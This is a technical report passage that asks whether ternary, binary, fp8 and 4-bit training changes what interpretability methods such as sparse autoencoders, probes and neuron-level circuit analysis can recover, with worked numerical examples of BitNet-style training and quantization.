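# Does low-precision training change what interpretability methods can find? Evidence from 1-bit, ternary, fp8 and 4-bit models

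## What do interpretability methods assume about a network?

Interpretability research tries to explain how a neural network produces its output by examining the numbers inside it. Researchers built its main tools on networks trained in full precision, which uses 16 or 32 bits per number. Some developers now train language models that need less memory and energy because they use fewer bits, with ternary weights (which can only be -1, 0 or +1) or arithmetic in 8-bit or 4-bit formats. Whether the tools still work on these models depends on whether three assumptions about how networks represent information still hold. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French". The assumptions are that features are sparse (few are active on any one input), that they are linear (each is a direction), and that facts and computations are localizable (they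 sit in identifiable layers, neurons or connections).

### Weights, activations and the residual stream

Weights are numbers that are set during training and then stay fixed. Activations are numbers the network computes from its input, so they vary with the text. A transformer, the usual kind of language model, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries one vector of activations per token, called the residual stream, through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which works on one token at a time. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the stream as a running sum, in which the vector after layer *i* equals the vector after layer *i* − 1 plus the outputs of layer *i*'s attention and MLP blocks.

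The hidden units of an MLP block are its neurons. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes each neuron as adding its activation times a fixed vector of weights to the stream. If the activation is 3 and the vector is (0.2, −0.1), the neuron adds (0.6, −0.3). On an input where the activation is 0, it adds nothing.

### Sparsity, and why it matters so much

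A vector of 4,096 numbers has room for only 4,096 exactly perpendicular directions, but text has many more properties than that. Under the superposition hypothesis, the network stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are nearly perpendicular.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) uses the example of storing three colours in two dimensions. Red, green and blue are arrows of length 1 on a plane, 120 degrees apart. The dot product of the stored vector with a colour's arrow gives the reading for that colour. Each arrow's dot product is 1 with itself and −0.5 with each of the others, and the −0.5s are interference. The standard toy model, which *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) sets out, then applies a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

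| Colours active (each at strength 1) | Dot products (red, green, blue) | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Red and green | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one colour is active, it is recovered perfectly. When two are active, both are recovered at half strength, and when all three are active, the arrows cancel and none can be recovered. So the scheme works well only if colours rarely occur together.

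Small networks do learn arrangements like this in training. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), a team at Anthropic trained a model to represent five features in two dimensions. When features were often active together, the model kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. As the team made features rarer, the model stored four of them as two opposed pairs, and then all five as a pentagon.

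A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network meant to separate features that are packed together in a network's activations. It rewrites an activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic design. An encoder multiplies the activation by a matrix, adds a bias and applies a ReLU, which yields one strength per dictionary entry, most of them zero. A decoder multiplies each entry's direction by its strength and adds up the results. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus α times the sum of the strengths, so α sets how heavily training penalises use of the dictionary.

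Suppose the dictionary is the colour arrows, with red at (1, 0) and green at (−0.5, 0.87), and the activation is (2, 0.2). Red alone, at strength 2, leaves a squared error of 0.04, while red at 2.12 plus green at 0.23 leaves no error. With α = 0.2, the loss is 0.04 + 0.40 = 0.44 for red alone and 0.47 for the exact version, so training favours red alone. That is the right result if the leftover 0.2 was noise, for instance from rounding, but if it was a faint, real trace of green, the SAE has discarded it.

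People often confuse superposition with polysemanticity, in which one neuron responds to seemingly unrelated things. The Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes the two. Two features can lie at right angles to each other and at 45 degrees to the neurons' axes. Each neuron then responds to both features, even though the network has enough dimensions for them and there is no superposition.

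### Linear directions, probes and steering

A linear probe is a classifier that predicts one property from the activations. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) follows the usual procedure of running labelled prompts through the model, saving the activation of the last token at a chosen layer, and fitting a logistic regression to the labels. Suppose the fitted weights are (1.5, −1) and the bias is −0.5. An activation of (2, 1) scores 3 − 1 − 0.5 = 1.5, which the logistic function turns into a probability of 82%.

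Steering uses the same geometry to intervene. The experimenter adds a vector to the activations while the model runs, often the difference between the mean activations on two contrasting sets of prompts. Adding (−1, 0.5) to the activation above gives (1, 1.5), and the probe's probability falls to 38%. The model's behaviour may not change, because a probe can pick up information that no later layer uses. Experimenters steer to test whether the behaviour changes. If it changes in the expected way, later layers do respond to that direction.

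"Linear" can mean that a network *encodes* features by adding up directions, or that a linear tool can *recover* them. The second claim is much stronger, but people often confuse the two. According to *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), when 100 of a million concepts are active at once, a nonlinear method can recover the active ones from about 920 dimensions, while a linear method needs about 20,000. A typical hidden size of 4,096 lies in between. (The figures leave out constant factors, so they are better evidence of the gap than of either threshold.) A failed linear probe therefore doesn't show that the feature is missing. Some features may also not be single directions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* cites recent work that found meaningful features with more complicated shapes.

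### Location, circuits and editing

Researchers use circuit analysis to find the small part of a network that produces a particular behaviour. A circuit is a set of units, such as neurons or SAE features, together with the causal links between them. To test a candidate circuit, they replace the activation of every unit outside it with that unit's average over a dataset, and check whether the behaviour remains. Then they ablate the circuit itself and keep the rest of the network.

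Arora and colleagues did this with subject-verb agreement. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is", and they measured the difference between the two scores. If the whole model gives a difference of 4.0, a model with everything averaged out gives 0.5, and the circuit alone gives 3.65, then the circuit's faithfulness is (3.65 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 0.9. If the rest of the model without the circuit gives 0.85, the circuit's completeness is (0.85 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 0.1. A perfect circuit would score 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness, where lower is better. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, Arora and colleagues came close to those scores with about 200 neurons.

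Editing starts from a location in the network and rewrites the weights there. In a simple case, a weight matrix maps a vector for a subject, (1, 0), to a vector for a fact about it, (2, 0). To change the output to (0, 3), the editor adds (−2, 3) to the matrix's first column. This doesn't change the output for (0, 1), which is at right angles to the subject, but the output for a unit vector at 60 degrees to the subject changes by half as much as the subject's. Superposition therefore makes editing harder too, because other features overlap with the one the editor wants to change, whether or not they are related to it.

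### Activations can have structure that weights lack

SAEs, probes, steering and most circuit analysis work on activations, although the links that circuit analysis traces run through weights. Another approach is to test, from the weights alone, whether the singular values of a weight matrix (roughly, how strongly it stretches different directions) differ from those of a random matrix.

Evidence from a network's weights can differ from evidence from its activations. A ternary row of weights (+1, 0, −1) applied to the input (0.31, 1.20, −0.72) gives 1.03. So coarse weights can still produce finely graded activations, and a direction in activation space may survive even if each weight can take only a few values. A random-looking matrix does not rule out readable features either. Barin-Pacela and colleagues rely on a classical result that a random Gaussian matrix, with high probability, compresses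 sparse vectors into fewer dimensions in a way that allows exact recovery, as long as enough dimensions remain. The theorem applies to the map from concepts to activations, not to a layer's weight matrix, so it does not settle anything about real models. But it does show that random-looking weights are not enough evidence that the activations contain nothing to find.

### What the tools get wrong at full precision

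GPT-2, Pythia, Gemma 2 and Llama 3 were all trained in full precision, and interpretability methods have well-documented problems on all of them. A bad result on a ternary model is therefore weak evidence that low precision caused the problem until someone compares it with the result on a similar full-precision model.

SAEs have a poor record as aids to probing. Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether adding SAE probes to a practitioner's options improved performance on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, using Gemma 2 9B for the main results. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 tasks, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered average test performance. They also gave no average gain when training data was scarce, one class was rare or some labels were wrong. Ordinary logistic regression generalised better than SAE probes to shifted data, such as prompts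 in another language or cartoon characters in place of historical figures.

Plain probes can also fail under superposition. Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained on some combinations of concepts and tested on combinations that were absent from training. A probe that is perfect on the training combinations can fail on the new ones, and SAEs failed as well. They traced most of the SAE failure to the learned dictionary, whose directions were substantially wrong. A slower method that solves each input from scratch did nearly perfectly with the true dictionary but still failed with the learned one.

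The features an SAE learns depend on its random seed, which matters more for comparing models than any other problem discussed here. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if its best match in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder. The two SAEs shared 42% of their features on Pythia 160M and 30% on Llama 3 8B, where the dictionary had 131,000 entries. Many of the unmatched features had sensible descriptions.

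If an SAE trained on a low-bit model shares a third of its features with an SAE trained on the full-precision original, the mismatch could be due entirely to the SAEs' different random seeds rather than to precision. The comparison needs a control that measures the overlap between two SAEs trained on the same model with different seeds.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give a more hopeful picture of what varies. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature recurred, matching features by decoder direction alone. About 52% reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% in at most 5% of them. The stable features carried most of the signal. Removing them damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features rarely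 recurred individually, but together they filled much the same lower-dimensional subspace in each run, so different runs may be describing the same subspace with different directions. Comparing whole subspaces across precisions should therefore be fairer than matching features one at a time.

Their other control, a GPT-2 with random weights, is worth copying. It had almost no stable features, yet automatic descriptions of the SAE's features could still score well. So interpretable-looking features in a low-bit model are, on their own, weak evidence that it learned anything like what the original model learned.

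### Are individual neurons readable after all?

SAEs became popular because individual neurons seemed too hard to interpret. In 2023 an automated project at OpenAI counted about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports a much higher figure for Qwen3-32B. Cammarata treats each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles", and finds that roughly 90% of poles have one main function and another 7% or so have two related ones. Cammarata helped to find the image-model circuit that introduced superposition to the field, but now thinks superposition was the wrong interpretation of it. The essay argues that most neurons that seem to mix concepts have instead expanded from a single idea, as when a neuron for "iy" comes to detect "diy",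 and then "do it yourself".

The essay presents its claim as a working hypothesis, its audits are preliminary, and the 90% figure depends on how "one job" is defined. But another Goodfire paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), supports the claim. The team zeroed the weakest 92.2% of activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's expert neurons, which belong to blocks that the model switches on selectively, and the loss (the model's prediction error) rose by only 2.9%. They also found that most neurons have a single dominant role, though some are polysemantic.

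*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from the Anthropic Fellows Program, examines what a neuron adds to the output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fires for both the password cracker John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs look unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds "John" to the output. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Facts were spread out, since making the model get one wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons mostly represented related concepts. This weakens the strict form of the localizable assumption, that each fact is stored in one place, but leaves a version that researchers can still use.

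Some evidence counts against Cammarata's view. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that principal components explain AlexNet, an early image classifier, better than neurons do, though Cammarata argues that older architectures were messier. A more difficult objection comes from *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a pseudonymous post by inneratom-ai (2026) covering 23 open models. With the rise in loss held at 2.9%, the share of neurons a model must keep on each token falls with size across the Gemma 3 family, from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number kept rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if each of those neurons had one clear function, there would be far too many to follow by hand.

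Neurons are convenient units for studying low-precision models because researchers don't have to train a dictionary, which avoids the seed problem of SAEs. Rounding a finished model keeps its neurons in place, so researchers can compare neuron 2,760 in the copy directly with neuron 2,760 in the original. They can't match neurons this way when a model is trained at low precision from the start, because separate training runs can put the same function in different neurons or divide it up differently.

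## How can a network learn with weights of only two or three values?

Networks learn by gradient descent, which changes each weight by a small amount at every training step. A ternary weight can't change by a small amount because it can only be −1, 0 or +1. Low-bit training therefore keeps two copies of every weight. The optimizer (the algorithm that updates the weights) adjusts a high-precision copy, called the latent weight, and the network computes with a rounded version of it. In *BitNet*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained language models this way from the first step, some with binary weights (−1 or +1) and some with ternary ones. The ternary design, BitNet b1.58, is named after log2(3) ≈ 1.58, the number of bits needed to record a choice among three values.

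### One BitNet training step

BitNet keeps the usual transformer layout but replaces the linear layers, which hold the weight matrices of the attention and MLP blocks, with a new layer called BitLinear. Suppose a BitLinear layer had only six latent weights: (0.9, −0.2, 0.05, −1.1, 0.4, −0.3).

BitLinear rounds the six weights by the absmean rule. It divides each weight by the mean absolute value of the matrix, rounds to the nearest integer, and clips anything beyond ±1. Here the mean is 2.95 / 6 = 0.49. Division gives (1.83, −0.41, 0.10, −2.24, 0.81, −0.61), and rounding and clipping give (1, 0, 0, −1, 1, −1). The layer also keeps 0.49 as a shared scale. Any weight whose magnitude is less than half the mean absolute value becomes zero, and every other weight keeps only its sign, so −1.1 and −0.3 both become −1.

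The binary version subtracts the average weight and keeps the signs, which gives (1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1). Binary weights can't be zero, so the weight of 0.05 counts as much as the weight of 0.9.

BitLinear next normalises the activations to a root mean square of 1, then converts them to 8-bit integers by the absmax rule, which scales each token's activations so that the largest absolute value becomes 127. The normalised activations (1.0, 1.4, 0.2, −1.0, −0.2, −1.4) become (91, 127, 18, −91, −18, −127). Each integer step represents 1.4 / 127 ≈ 0.011, so rounding loses little precision unless an outlier in one channel makes the steps too coarse for the others.

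The forward pass then needs only addition and subtraction. With the ternary weights, the sum is 91 + 91 − 18 + 127 = 291. Multiplying it by the two scales, 0.49 and 0.011, undoes the scaling and gives 1.58. The unrounded latent weights would have given 2.07.

The backward pass is harder because rounding has a derivative of zero almost everywhere. If a weight changes from −0.2 to −0.201, it still rounds to 0 and the loss does not change, so exact gradients would never update any weight. BitNet uses the straight-through estimator, an approximation in which the backward pass treats rounding and clipping as if they returned their input unchanged, so the latent weight receives the gradient computed for the rounded weight. The PyTorch code computes `w + (quant(w) - w).detach()`, which equals `quant(w)`, but `detach()` excludes the bracketed term from differentiation, so the gradient is that of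 `w`.

Suppose that the output was too high, and that the loss rises by 1 for each unit the output rises. The gradient for each weight is then the activation it multiplies. With plain gradient descent, a learning rate of 0.02 (much larger than in practice) and the same input twice, the layer changes like this:

| | Latent weights | Ternary weights | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.90, −0.20, 0.05, −1.10, 0.40, −0.30 | 1, 0, 0, −1, 1, −1 | 1.58 |
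| After one update | 0.88, −0.23, 0.05, −1.08, 0.40, −0.27 | 1, 0, 0, −1, 1, −1 | 1.56 |
| After two updates | 0.86, −0.26, 0.04, −1.06, 0.41, −0.24 | 1, −1, 0, −1, 1, −1 | 0.86 |

The first update changes no ternary weight, and the output moves slightly only because the shared scale changes. The second update moves one latent weight past the threshold, and the output drops by almost half. Each latent weight is a running total of many small gradients, and its ternary weight changes only when that total crosses a threshold.

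Wang and colleagues found that many updates had no effect on the ternary weights, especially early in training, and that the best remedy was a higher learning rate. Their 3-billion-parameter ternary model started at six times the rate of its 16-bit counterpart. Halfway through training, they lowered the rate and switched off weight decay, which steadily shrinks weights towards zero. They treat the size of a latent weight as a confidence score. A latent weight of −1.1 is many updates away from a different ternary value, while one of −0.2 is only a few away. Weight decay doesn't flip ternary weights by itself, because the rounding threshold shrinks along with the latent weights. But it makes each later gradient step larger relative to the weights, so the ternary weights flip more often.

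### What stays in high precision

Only the weight matrices inside BitLinear layers become ternary. The token embeddings (the table that turns each token into a vector), the output layer, the normalisation steps and the residual stream all stay in higher precision, as do the gradients and optimizer states. Wang and colleagues reason that normalisation and residual additions take little computation, and that choosing the next token requires precise probabilities.

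Of the items on that list, the residual stream matters most for interpretability. BitLinear converts its result back to ordinary floating-point numbers before adding it to the stream, so a probe or an SAE on a ternary model reads the same kind of vector as on any other model. The low precision affects how layers read from the stream and write to it.

The exempt parts can make up a large share of a small model. In *TernaryLM*, Nargund and Shukla (2026) trained a ternary model with 132 million parameters but kept its embeddings and output layer in 32-bit precision, because rounding the embeddings had caused "severe vocabulary collapse" in early experiments. With a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens and a width of 768, these two parts hold about 47 million parameters, more than a third of the model.

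### Training in 8 and 4 bits

Training in fp8 or in a 4-bit format uses many of the same techniques, including high-precision latent weights, but it restricts the weights far less. The usual fp8 format, E4M3, uses one bit for the sign, four for the exponent and three for the fraction. It can represent eight evenly spaced values from 1 up to 2, eight more from 2 up to 4, and so on, which keeps the rounding error below about 6% of the number. The usual 4-bit format has only the values 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6 and their negatives.

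Both formats cover a narrow range, so each block of numbers shares a scale that maps its largest member to the top of the range. The table below compares the three formats on the same six weights, with the scale left unrounded. The last column is the cosine similarity between the rounded and original weights, where 1 means the same direction.

| Format | Distinct values | The six weights after rounding | Cosine |
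|---|---|---|---|
| Ternary | 3 | 0.49, 0, 0, −0.49, 0.49, −0.49 | 0.89 |
| 4-bit float | 15 | 0.73, −0.18, 0.09, −1.10, 0.37, −0.28 | 0.995 |
| fp8 (E4M3) | 253 | 0.86, −0.20, 0.05, −1.10, 0.39, −0.29 | 0.9998 |

The 4-bit version still distinguishes large weights from small ones. The ternary version mostly doesn't.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes an fp8 recipe for a large model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Each group of 128 activations and each 128-by-128 block of weights has its own scale, so an outlier reduces precision only within its own group or block. The main matrix multiplications take fp8 inputs in both the forward and the backward pass. Embeddings, the output layer, normalisation and the attention operation stay at 16 or 32 bits, and the latent weights and accumulated gradients stay at 32.

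The running totals inside a matrix multiplication can also lose precision. If a total can hold only three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 leaves 100, and thousands of small terms can vanish this way. DeepSeek found that its chips kept only about 14 bits while adding up fp8 products. In a test with sums of 4,096 terms, the error reached almost 2%. DeepSeek therefore moved each partial sum to a 32-bit register after every 128 terms. In trials on two smaller models, each trained on about a trillion tokens, the loss stayed within 0.25% of a 16-bit run, which is about as much as it varies by chance. Nobody has published an otherwise identical version of V3 trained in 16-bit precision, so nobody can compare the two models' features.

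Four-bit training needs more protection. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) compared recipes for training models with 8 and 30 billion parameters in NVFP4, an NVIDIA format. These recipes round activations and gradients to 4 bits as well as weights. Ordinary rounding can repeatedly push gradients in the same direction, and this bias builds up over a long run. One remedy is stochastic rounding, in which a number 30% of the way from one permitted value to the next rounds up 30% of the time, so the average is right. The paper's best recipe replaces stochastic rounding with a less noisy method that is also unbiased. It also rotates blocks of numbers before the backward-pass multiplications, which spreads outliers across each block. The rotations cancel out in the product, so they do not rotate the directions or neurons that interpretability tools examine.

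After a trillion tokens, the best recipe's training loss was less than 1.2% above a 16-bit run's on the 8B model and less than 0.81% above on the 30B model. But both models kept the last 15% of their layers in 16 bits throughout. When every layer of the 8B model was in 4 bits, training diverged after 300 billion tokens. Both models also mix attention with Mamba layers, which pass information between tokens in another way, so a pure transformer might behave differently.

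That failure suggests that 4-bit training is milder only in some respects. It restricts the weights much less than BitNet does, but it is harsher on gradients, which BitNet leaves in high precision, and on activations, which BitNet keeps at 8 bits. A single bit count doesn't capture these differences, and researchers who compare a BitNet model with an NVFP4 model are changing several things at once.

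### Can ternary weights carry linear features?

A layer reads a linear feature by taking the dot product of its input with a row of weights. If each weight can take only three values, the row can usually only approximate the feature's direction.

Suppose we replace each weight in a row with its sign, +1 or −1. If the original weights are independent draws from a Gaussian (bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the cosine between the original row and the row of signs is the average absolute weight, √(2/π) ≈ 0.80. Its square, 2/π ≈ 0.64, is the share of the original row's squared length that lies along the row of signs.

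Absmean rounding does better. Its threshold is half the average absolute weight, or 0.40, and 31% of Gaussian weights fall below it and become zero. The cosine is the average of |w| over the surviving weights, counting the others as zero, divided by the square root of the share that survive:

0.737 / √0.690 ≈ 0.89

Squaring the cosine of 0.89 gives 0.79, so ternary rounding preserves about 79% of the signal power. It preserves more than binary rounding because it can set small weights to zero, while binary rounding inflates them. If inputs are equally likely to point in any direction, the cosine is also the correlation between the outputs of the rounded row of weights and the original row.

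Superposition also requires many directions that barely overlap, and ternary vectors can provide them. The typical cosine between two random directions in *n* dimensions is about 1/√*n*, or 0.02 in the 2,560 dimensions of Wang and colleagues' 2.7-billion-parameter binary model. This holds for random ternary vectors as well as Gaussian ones, however many zeros the ternary vectors contain. If 100 other features are active at equal strength in random directions, their interference typically adds up to about 0.02 × √100 = 0.2 for both a ternary row and a full-precision row. The full-precision row responds to its own feature at strength 1 and the ternary row, scaled to the same length, responds at 0.89, so ternary rounding weakens the signal without adding interference.

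This calculation shows what ternary weights can do, but training may not produce the Gaussian weights it assumes. Nargund and Shukla set a weight to zero when its magnitude is below half a standard deviation, which would zero 38% of Gaussian weights. In their trained model, 45% to 62% of the weights were zero, depending on the layer. So more of the latent weights were near zero than in a Gaussian distribution, and the 79% figure doesn't apply directly to their model.

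A more serious problem is that rounding can preserve most of each matrix and still ruin the network's performance. Hugging Face's *Fine-tuning LLMs to 1.58bit* (2024) describes an attempt to convert Llama 3 8B, whose weights look roughly Gaussian. By the calculation above, rounding should have kept about 79% of the power in each matrix. But the loss started at about 13, the same as for a network with random weights. Even when every pair of weights had its own scale, the loss started at about 11, against 1.45 without weight rounding. Small errors in one layer feed into the next, and real inputs are heavily concentrated in some directions. A cosine of 0.89 per row is evidently not enough for a model that was not trained with rounding.

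Further training repaired much of the damage. The team phased in the rounding gradually, using w + λ(quant(w) − w) with λ rising from 0 to 1 over the first 1,000 steps. After 10 billion tokens, the perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) on Wikipedia text was 12.2. Neither the perplexity nor the cosine can show whether this training recovers the old features or builds new ones.

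### How good are natively low-bit models?

A ternary network can learn to predict text about as well as a 16-bit one. This matters for interpretability because if ternary models were much worse, any change in their features might only reflect that. The closest comparison comes from Wang and colleagues, who trained ternary and 16-bit models of the same size on the same 100 billion tokens. At 700 million parameters, the ternary model had a perplexity of 12.87, against 12.33 for the 16-bit model. At 3 billion, the ternary model was slightly better, with 9.91 against 10.04. The pairs also differ in learning rate and weight decay, so they aren't perfect controls.

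At these bit widths, models trained with the rounding in place perform much better than models rounded after training. In a separate experiment with 6.7-billion-parameter models, a 16-bit model reached a perplexity of 15.19 and a model trained with binary weights reached 17.07. The best method for rounding the finished 16-bit model to 2 bits gave 70.43, and rounding it to 1 bit gave perplexities with more than 20 digits.

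TernaryLM is less encouraging. On a collection of simple children's stories, its perplexity was 58.42, while an otherwise identical 32-bit model reached 28.25. As Nargund and Shukla stress, the ternary model overfitted much less, since its perplexity on the training text was almost as high. But the 32-bit model was still far better on text it had not seen. TernaryLM is small and had not learned its task very well, so if a feature is missing from it, the model may just never have learned that feature.

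The main model for this subject is Microsoft's BitNet b1.58 2B4T, described in *BitNet b1.58 2B4T Technical Report* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Ma and colleagues trained the model, which has about 2 billion parameters, from scratch on 4 trillion tokens, then tuned it on conversations and human preferences. Its BitLinear layers use ternary weights and 8-bit activations. Its MLP neurons use squared ReLU, which squares ReLU's output, so 0.5 becomes 0.25 and 2 becomes 4. Ma and colleagues chose this function partly because it could make activations sparser. Most comparable models use a smoother function, SwiGLU. If BitNet's neurons turn out to be unusually sparse or easy to read, the activation function may be the reason.

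The model averages 54.19 across 16 benchmarks, slightly below the 55.23 of Qwen2.5 1.5B, a full-precision model from Alibaba. The table shows results on three of those benchmarks for both models and for a 4-bit version of the Qwen model, which Ma and colleagues took from an existing release.

| | BitNet b1.58 2B4T | Qwen2.5 1.5B, 16-bit | Qwen2.5 1.5B, rounded to 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 53.17 | 60.25 | 58.06 |
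| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 58.38 | 56.79 | 50.57 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 53.48 | 50.12 | 47.84 |
| Memory without embeddings | 0.4 GB | 2.6 GB | 0.7 GB |

BitNet does worse on knowledge, even compared with the rounded copy, and better on the other two. These results show that the model is competent, but they can't isolate the effect of ternary weights, since Qwen trained on 18 trillion tokens of different data. The memory figures also make BitNet look a little better than it is. At a width of 2,560, a 16-bit embedding table for its 128,256 tokens would take about 0.66 GB, more than all the ternary weights together.

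Microsoft publishes the model in two main forms, as packed ternary weights for running it and as 16-bit latent weights for further training. The trained network never computes with the latent weights directly, so interpretability researchers who analyse them without first rounding them are studying different numbers from those that produce the model's behaviour.

### How developers made the models in the evidence

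Labels such as "1-bit", "4-bit" and "native" often describe the released file, but this report is about training, so the table sorts the main models by when low precision was introduced.

| Model | During pretraining | After pretraining | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| BitNet b1.58 2B4T | Ternary weights, 8-bit activations | Same | Native ternary |
| TernaryLM | Ternary weights | Same | Native ternary, very small |
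| TriLM (Spectra suite) | Ternary weights | Same | Native ternary |
| FloatLM (Spectra suite) | 16-bit | Same | Full-precision match for TriLM |
| Llama3-8B-1.58 | Full precision | Ternary QAT | Converted by further training |
| Bonsai 27B (Prism ML) | That of Qwen3.6-27B | Conversion to binary or ternary | Converted |
| DeepSeek-V3 | fp8 | fp8 release | Native fp8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | fp8, through V3's base model | fp8 release | Native fp8 |
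| DeepSeek-V4 | fp8 | 4-bit QAT on expert weights | Native fp8, then late 4-bit QAT |
| gpt-oss | No low precision reported | 4-bit expert weights in post-training | Late 4-bit training |
| Kimi K2 | 16-bit computation, some activations stored in fp8 | fp8 release | Rounded for release |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | That of Kimi K2 | 4-bit QAT on expert weights | Late 4-bit QAT |

The Spectra suite allows the cleanest comparison among the ternary models because its developers trained TriLM and FloatLM models of matching sizes on the same data. A difference between a TriLM and the FloatLM of the same size is therefore much better evidence about ternary training than a difference between BitNet and Qwen.

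Neurohive's *Bonsai 27B* describes how the startup Prism ML converted the finished Qwen3.6-27B to binary or ternary weights, with a separate scale for each group of 128. Unlike BitNet's, its low-bit weights include the embeddings and the output layer. The ternary version averages 80.49 over 15 benchmarks, against 85.07 for the original. But its features could be left over from Qwen's full-precision training, so it can't be used to determine what a network learns when its weights are ternary from the start. People often mistake it for a model trained that way. An unrelated 0.5-billion-parameter model from the company deepgrove, also called Bonsai, was trained with low-bit weights from the start.

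The label "post-training quantized" can also be misleading. Ma and colleagues apply it to Llama3-8B-1.58, which averages 49.75 on 11 benchmarks, compared with 60.68 for BitNet. But Hugging Face trained the Llama model on 100 billion tokens with ternary weights in the forward pass, which is quantization-aware training (QAT). Simply rounding Llama 3's weights without this training would have made the model useless.

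Most of the large "4-bit" models used 4-bit weights only late in training, and only for some of their parameters. They are mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few of their expert blocks for each token. The experts hold most of the parameters, so developers compress those and keep much of the rest at higher precision. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI quantized the expert weights to MXFP4 during post-training. This format takes 4.25 bits per weight, with 4 bits for the number itself and a quarter of a bit for its share of an 8-bit scale used by 32 weights. The larger model's file size, 60.8 GiB, is roughly what we would expect if everything else stayed at 16 bits.

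DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes 4-bit quantization-aware training (QAT) during post-training. Each forward pass rounds the experts' 32-bit latent weights to MXFP4, then converts them to fp8 for the multiplication. The second conversion loses nothing because fp8 has enough spare range to absorb the block scales, so DeepSeek could reuse its fp8 training system unchanged. Gradients pass straight through the rounding to the latent weights, as in BitNet. During reinforcement learning, the model generates text using the real 4-bit weights, so its behaviour in training matches its behaviour after release. The base checkpoints, from before post-training, are in fp8 according to SemiAnalysis' *推理仪表板 / 模型*, a dashboard of model specifications. Researchers can therefore study V4 from before or after the 4-bit stage, though post-training changed much else besides precision.

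Moonshot AI's Kimi models differ in the same way. The company stored some of Kimi K2's activations in fp8 to save memory but avoided fp8 in the computation itself, so the released weights were converted to fp8 after training. Its model card for Kimi K2 Thinking, reproduced in DeepInfra's *Kimi K2 Thinking*, describes QAT with 4-bit integer weights for the experts during post-training, and NVIDIA's *moonshotai / kimi-k2-thinking* gives the same timing. By then the model had learned from trillions of tokens with 16-bit arithmetic. If its features look normal, that is evidence that they can survive late 4-bit training, but not that they would have formed under 4-bit training from the start.

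## What does rounding a finished model do to its features?

Post-training quantization (PTQ) takes a model that has finished training in full precision and rounds its weights. It is the easiest kind of low precision to study because the rounded model can be compared with the original. Researchers can give both versions the same text and check, token by token, whether a feature responds the same way. But these experiments can't show which features a model would learn if it were trained at low precision.

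### Round-to-nearest

The simplest method is round-to-nearest, which needs no data and no training. With *b* bits, the largest integer level is q = 2^(b−1) − 1, which is 7 at 4 bits and 127 at 8 bits. Weights that share a scale get the step size

s = max|w| / q

and each weight *w* becomes s × round(w / s). The table applies this to the six weights from the BitNet example.

| | Step | The six weights after rounding | Largest error |
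|---|---|---|---|
| Original | | 0.90, −0.20, 0.05, −1.10, 0.40, −0.30 | |
| 5 bits | 0.073 | 0.88, −0.22, 0.07, −1.10, 0.37, −0.29 | 0.033 |
| 4 bits | 0.157 | 0.94, −0.16, 0, −1.10, 0.47, −0.31 | 0.071 |

If rounding errors spread evenly between −s/2 and s/2, where s is the rounding step, their average square is s²/12. Removing a bit roughly doubles the step, so it roughly quadruples the error power. Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, confirmed this on Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google. The mean absolute error of the weights doubled from 0.000095 at 8 bits to 0.000190 at 7, and about doubled again with each further bit removed. These errors look tiny even at 6 bits, where the rounded weight matrices still had an average cosine similarity of 0.999 with the originals.

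### How many features survive?

In the main experiment, Duan measured how such errors affect SAE features, using public SAEs trained on the full-precision versions of Gemma-2-2B and the much smaller Pythia-70M. Duan applied the same frozen (unchanged) SAE to each model and its rounded copies, so random seeds can't affect the comparison.

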